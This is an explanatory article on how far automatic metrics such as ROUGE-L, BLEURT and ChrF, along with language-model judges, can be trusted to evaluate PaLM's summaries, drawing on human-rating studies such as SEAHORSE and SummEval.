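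The researchers also caution that automatic scores are nearly useless for judging a single text, although averages over many outputs can rank models much as people would. A good average doesn't prove that anyone would find the summaries useful. The study also did not measure invented facts, leaked private information or toxic language, all of which the researchers expected such models to produce. ROUGE-L does little to catch factual errors, since a summary that changed the number of deaths in an accident would lose very little of its score.

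The researchers also examined how many test examples are needed to compare models. Running all the models on the full test sets had required generating about two million texts. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from each test set and compared all 45 pairs of ten setups, four prompted and six finetuned. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks both models' scores together and checks whether one model's scores tend to be higher. They concluded that 500 examples are enough for a stable ranking on most datasets, and 100 on some.

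That conclusion looks a little optimistic. With 500 examples, the share of model pairs that the test could distinguish ranged from 30 percent on one WikiLingua task to 93 percent on another. On ToTTo it was 59 percent, rising to 83 percent with 7,500 examples. Many of the pairs were also easy to distinguish, since 24 of the 45 compared a prompted model with a finetuned one. A sample of 500 is probably enough to show that finetuned PaLM beats prompted LaMDA, but a team choosing between two similar models may need many more.

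Maynez and colleagues would rather spend a limited budget on more tasks than on more examples of one task. They imagine two tasks, each with a 10 percent risk of ranking the models wrongly with 500 examples and a 5 percent risk with 1,000. A team that can afford 1,000 examples could spend them all on one task and accept the 5 percent risk. If it splits them between the two tasks, and the errors are independent, then

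probability that both rankings are wrong = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

probability that exactly one is wrong = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

probability that at least one is wrong = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The researchers give the first two figures. Splitting the budget makes it much less likely that all the evidence is misleading, but almost four times as likely that some of it is. When the two tasks produce different rankings, the team knows something is wrong but not which ranking to believe. A third task could break the tie.

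The argument also depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful if every task uses the same score. ROUGE-L penalizes a model for writing too much, whether it is describing restaurants or summarizing news, so adding tasks would only repeat the same error.

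## How far can PaLM's writing scores be trusted?

PaLM's automatic scores are a fairly good measure of how closely it could imitate a test's reference texts, but weak evidence of how good its writing was. People who read its summaries sometimes ranked them in the opposite order from their ROUGE-L scores. Gehrmann published a general argument against such scores in February 2022, two months before Google announced PaLM.

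### Gehrmann's case against the usual scores

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, reviewed about 20 years of criticism of how researchers test machine-written text. They argue that the usual tests help researchers pick the best of several models but not find out how good that model is. They also checked 66 natural language generation papers from 2021 conferences. Of the 65 to which the question applied, 31 (48 percent) made claims about the overall quality of a system's output without measuring it. All the papers that introduced summarization models at the field's main conferences that year reported ROUGE, and 69 percent reported no other metric.

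Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L can rank a wrong answer above a nearly right one. A lecture slide from Stanford (2025) pairs the reference "They walked to the grocery store" with the output "The woman went to the hardware store." The longest sequence they share is "to the store", so ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (6 + 7) = 0.46. This output names the wrong store, yet its score is about PaLM's one-shot average for restaurant descriptions. "On foot, the group reached a supermarket" is much closer in meaning but scores only 0.15.

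A model can also raise its similarity score by reproducing a reference's faults. In XSum, the reference is the article's opening sentence, which the model never sees and which often contains facts missing from the rest of the article. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an analysis that found unsupported information in more than 70 percent of XSum's references. For XL-Sum, the figure was 25 to 40 percent. A model that correctly guesses a politician's first name can therefore outscore one that uses only what is in the article.

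In the abstract of his Stanford talk that November, Gehrmann complained that claims about new models were based on anecdotes or on mostly English tests "with flawed metrics". His slides include PaLM among models judged by indirect measures of writing quality.

Gehrmann's later work on PaLM only partly followed his own advice. He and his colleagues recommend combining a learned score such as BLEURT with at least one measure that checks whether the output's information is right. The later study, by Maynez and colleagues including Gehrmann, used BLEURT, ROUGE and ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters. All three compare the output with a reference, not with the source.

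### A warning from GPT-3

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) tested whether readers agreed with the scores. It used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, which were too recent for the older models to have seen. Three systems summarized each article: a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, a finetuned summarizer called BRIO, and T0, a model trained on many tasks, including summarization. Three people then chose the best and worst summaries of each article.

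Readers overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though they scored about 7 points lower on average than the best earlier models' on ROUGE-L, an automatic test. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they had generally assumed that a gap of 5 points or more matched what people preferred.

BRIO's failures help explain the conflict. It was trained on XSum, where articles always lack their opening sentence, and its output was very poor for about 30 percent of complete BBC articles. One "summary" was just a caption, "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these outputs before showing the summaries to readers, so the readers' preference for GPT-3 was not simply due to these failures.

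They also criticize the original PaLM paper and others for evaluating prompted summaries only with unreliable automatic scores. But their result does not apply directly to PaLM, because PaLM had no special training in following instructions. GPT-3's BBC summaries were also longer, about 28 words compared with 20 for the other two systems, and readers may have liked the extra detail.

### What people thought of PaLM's summaries

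*SEAHORSE* (2023), a study by Elizabeth Clark, Gehrmann and colleagues, provides better evidence about PaLM. They collected human ratings of more than 96,000 summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The summaries came from eight models and the original references, and the articles came from four of the GEM datasets on which Maynez and colleagues tested PaLM. Two of the eight models were versions of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, one given a single worked example and the other finetuned.

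The raters were trained, full-time staff. They first saw a summary alone and answered whether they could understand it, whether it repeated itself needlessly and whether it was grammatical. Then they saw the article and answered whether it supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main ideas and whether it was concise. They never saw the reference while rating a model's summary, so a model gained nothing by resembling it. The table gives the percentage of summaries that passed each question:

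| Question | References | mT5, finetuned | PaLM, one-shot | PaLM, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 97 | 96 | 88 | 98 |
| No needless repetition | 97 | 94 | 85 | 98 |
| Grammatical | 91 | 88 | 79 | 90 |
| Fully supported by the article | 54 | 55 | 71 | 69 |
| Captures the main ideas | 68 | 65 | 57 | 71 |
| Concise | 43 | 43 | 47 | 56 |

Finetuned PaLM did as well as the references or better on every question except grammar, where it was one point behind. Finetuning also made PaLM's summaries more readable and better at capturing the main ideas, and human ratings on those points were consistent with the ROUGE-L scores. Even after finetuning, nearly a third of the summaries contained something the article did not support.

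One-shot PaLM's good result on support is less impressive because the model often copied from the article. In 14 percent of its summaries, the first fifth of the summary exactly matched the beginning of the article. Copied text is nearly always faithful to its source, but people who ask for a summary usually want more than the article's opening.

The averages also hide a reversal. For Spanish news articles from XL-Sum, people and ROUGE-L put the systems in opposite orders. The ROUGE-L scores here come from Maynez and colleagues, and the percentages from *SEAHORSE*:

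| Spanish XL-Sum | ROUGE-L | Supported | Main ideas | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | – | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| mT5, finetuned | 33.9 | 39% | 43% | 23% |
| PaLM, finetuned | 34.3 | 50% | 66% | 41% |
| PaLM, one-shot | 17.4 | 76% | 70% | 64% |

One-shot PaLM had half the ROUGE-L score of the finetuned models but the best ratings for content. Raters scored the references poorly, and finetuning probably taught the models to write more like them. Gehrmann and colleagues had described this fault in 2022. One-shot PaLM was still less readable, with 85 percent of its summaries grammatical compared with 98 percent after finetuning.

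ROUGE-L also failed to reveal a serious problem with finetuned PaLM's summaries on MLSum, the other Spanish news dataset. PaLM scored just 1.2 points below mT5, but raters found only 2 percent of PaLM's summaries grammatical, compared with 86 percent of mT5's. The raters could understand 99 percent of PaLM's summaries, so the cause was probably one recurring fault.

*SEAHORSE* also casts doubt on the idea that PaLM's one-shot scores were low because it wrote too much. PaLM's median one-shot summary in that study had 254 characters, only 12 percent more than the median reference's 227. A few very long outputs could explain the much higher average length in the earlier tests, so the length penalty may have been small for most of PaLM's summaries.

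Human ratings are also noisy. Two people rating the same summary agreed 93 percent of the time on whether it was understandable but only 68 percent on whether it captured the main ideas. The two-point gap between PaLM's versions on support means little, but the 14-point gap on main ideas is probably real. *SEAHORSE* covers only summaries, so it provides no such check on PaLM's descriptions of restaurants and tables.

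### Do the scores at least rank systems correctly?

Maynez and colleagues trust average scores to rank whole systems, but not to judge single texts. Random errors on individual texts can cancel out in an average. But if a score is biased against one kind of system, averaging over more texts will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Their evidence that averages rank systems well comes from translation, a task they left out of their own study. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems at Microsoft. For each pair of systems, they checked whether an automatic score and the human ratings favored the same one. BLEU matched the human preference on 75 percent of pairs and BLEURT on 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among pairs with a statistically clear difference in human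 ratings, the match rose to 88 percent for BLEU and 94 percent for BLEURT.

The evidence from summarization is much worse. For *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated 16 summarization models' work on 100 news articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers then compared the resulting rankings with those from automatic scores, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses the same statistic because it reflects how researchers use scores in practice, which is to decide which of two systems is better. If no systems tie, then

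tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

share of pairs ranked the same way = (1 + tau) / 2

ROUGE-L's tau for relevance was 0.24, so it agreed with the experts on about 62 percent of pairs. For coherence, its tau was 0.07, or about 54 percent of pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. The same conversion allows a rough comparison with translation:

| Score | Translation, overall quality | Summaries, relevance |
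|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75% | 61% |
| ChrF | 76% | 79% |
| ROUGE-L | – | 62% |

The difference in task explains part of the gap. A translation has to convey everything in the original sentence, so two good ones usually have a lot in common, whereas two good summaries may pick different facts. Microsoft's references were also better, because professional translators wrote them and a second translator checked each one. In *SummEval*, the experts gave the references 3.77 out of 5 for relevance, lower than the 4.14 they gave a program that just copied the first three sentences of each article.

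But the task can't be the whole explanation, because ChrF did about as well on summaries as on translations. ROUGE-L seems to have been a poor choice of main score, and the ChrF results in Maynez and colleagues' appendix may be a better guide to PaLM's rank. This conclusion is tentative because *SummEval* covers few systems and scored summaries against 11 references for each article, while XSum and XL-Sum have one.

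A score can also look more reliable than it is if the test includes one very bad system. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that such outliers often lead researchers to trust translation scores too much. LaMDA could have this effect in the PaLM comparisons. Its ROUGE-L score for describing tables was 5.6, while every other prompted model scored at least 40, so almost any measure would have put it last. LaMDA's last place is therefore weak evidence that ROUGE-L can separate PaLM from GPT-3.5.

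Readers can therefore reasonably trust a large ROUGE-L gap between two systems that write in the same way, such as finetuned models of different sizes. The scores are much less reliable for comparing prompted PaLM with finetuned PaLM, as the Spanish results show.

### Language models as judges

A newer approach is to have a language model read the article and grade the summary without a reference summary. *SEAHORSE* finetuned mT5 on its human ratings to produce six such models, one for each question the raters answered. When raters had accepted one summary for its main ideas and rejected another, the model for that question scored the accepted one higher about 80 percent of the time. On whether the article supported the summary, the figure was 85 percent. Comparing the summary with the article using ROUGE-L gave only 53 and 55 percent, respectively.

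One of their examples is a summary of advice on how not to cry at a funeral: "Make your face feel emotional. Relax your face. Relax your face." The first sentence is the opposite of what the article recommends. The summary scored higher on ROUGE-L than about 80 percent of the others, but the judge gave it 0.15 out of 1 for support, and the human rater rejected it too.

Such judges remove the problem of bad references but have their own biases. Kocmi and colleagues warn that a learned score may contain hard-to-find biases from its training data, whereas anyone can see which words raised a word-overlap score. General-purpose chat models used as judges tend to favor longer answers and text that resembles their own, and their verdict can change with the order of the two answers they compare. A judge can also fail on a new kind of writing. Goyal and colleagues found that models trained to detect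 factual errors, which needed no references, could not reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries.

Claims about how well a judge agrees with people are also hard to compare. *AllSummedUp* (2025), which retested summarization scores on the *SummEval* data, notes that researchers still have no standard way to measure that agreement. *SummEval* used Kendall's tau, while G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, reported Spearman's correlation. Both are based on ranks, but Spearman's is usually larger for the same data. A new judge can therefore seem better partly because its developers chose a different statistic.

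In July 2025, Gehrmann advised testing a system in the setting where it will be used rather than relying on its developer's benchmark scores. His 2022 survey had already called for more tests of whether a text helps people do something, and cited research which found that a text's usefulness may be unrelated to how closely it resembles human writing. For PaLM's restaurant descriptions, researchers could ask diners to choose a restaurant from the descriptions, then count how many got the food and price they wanted.
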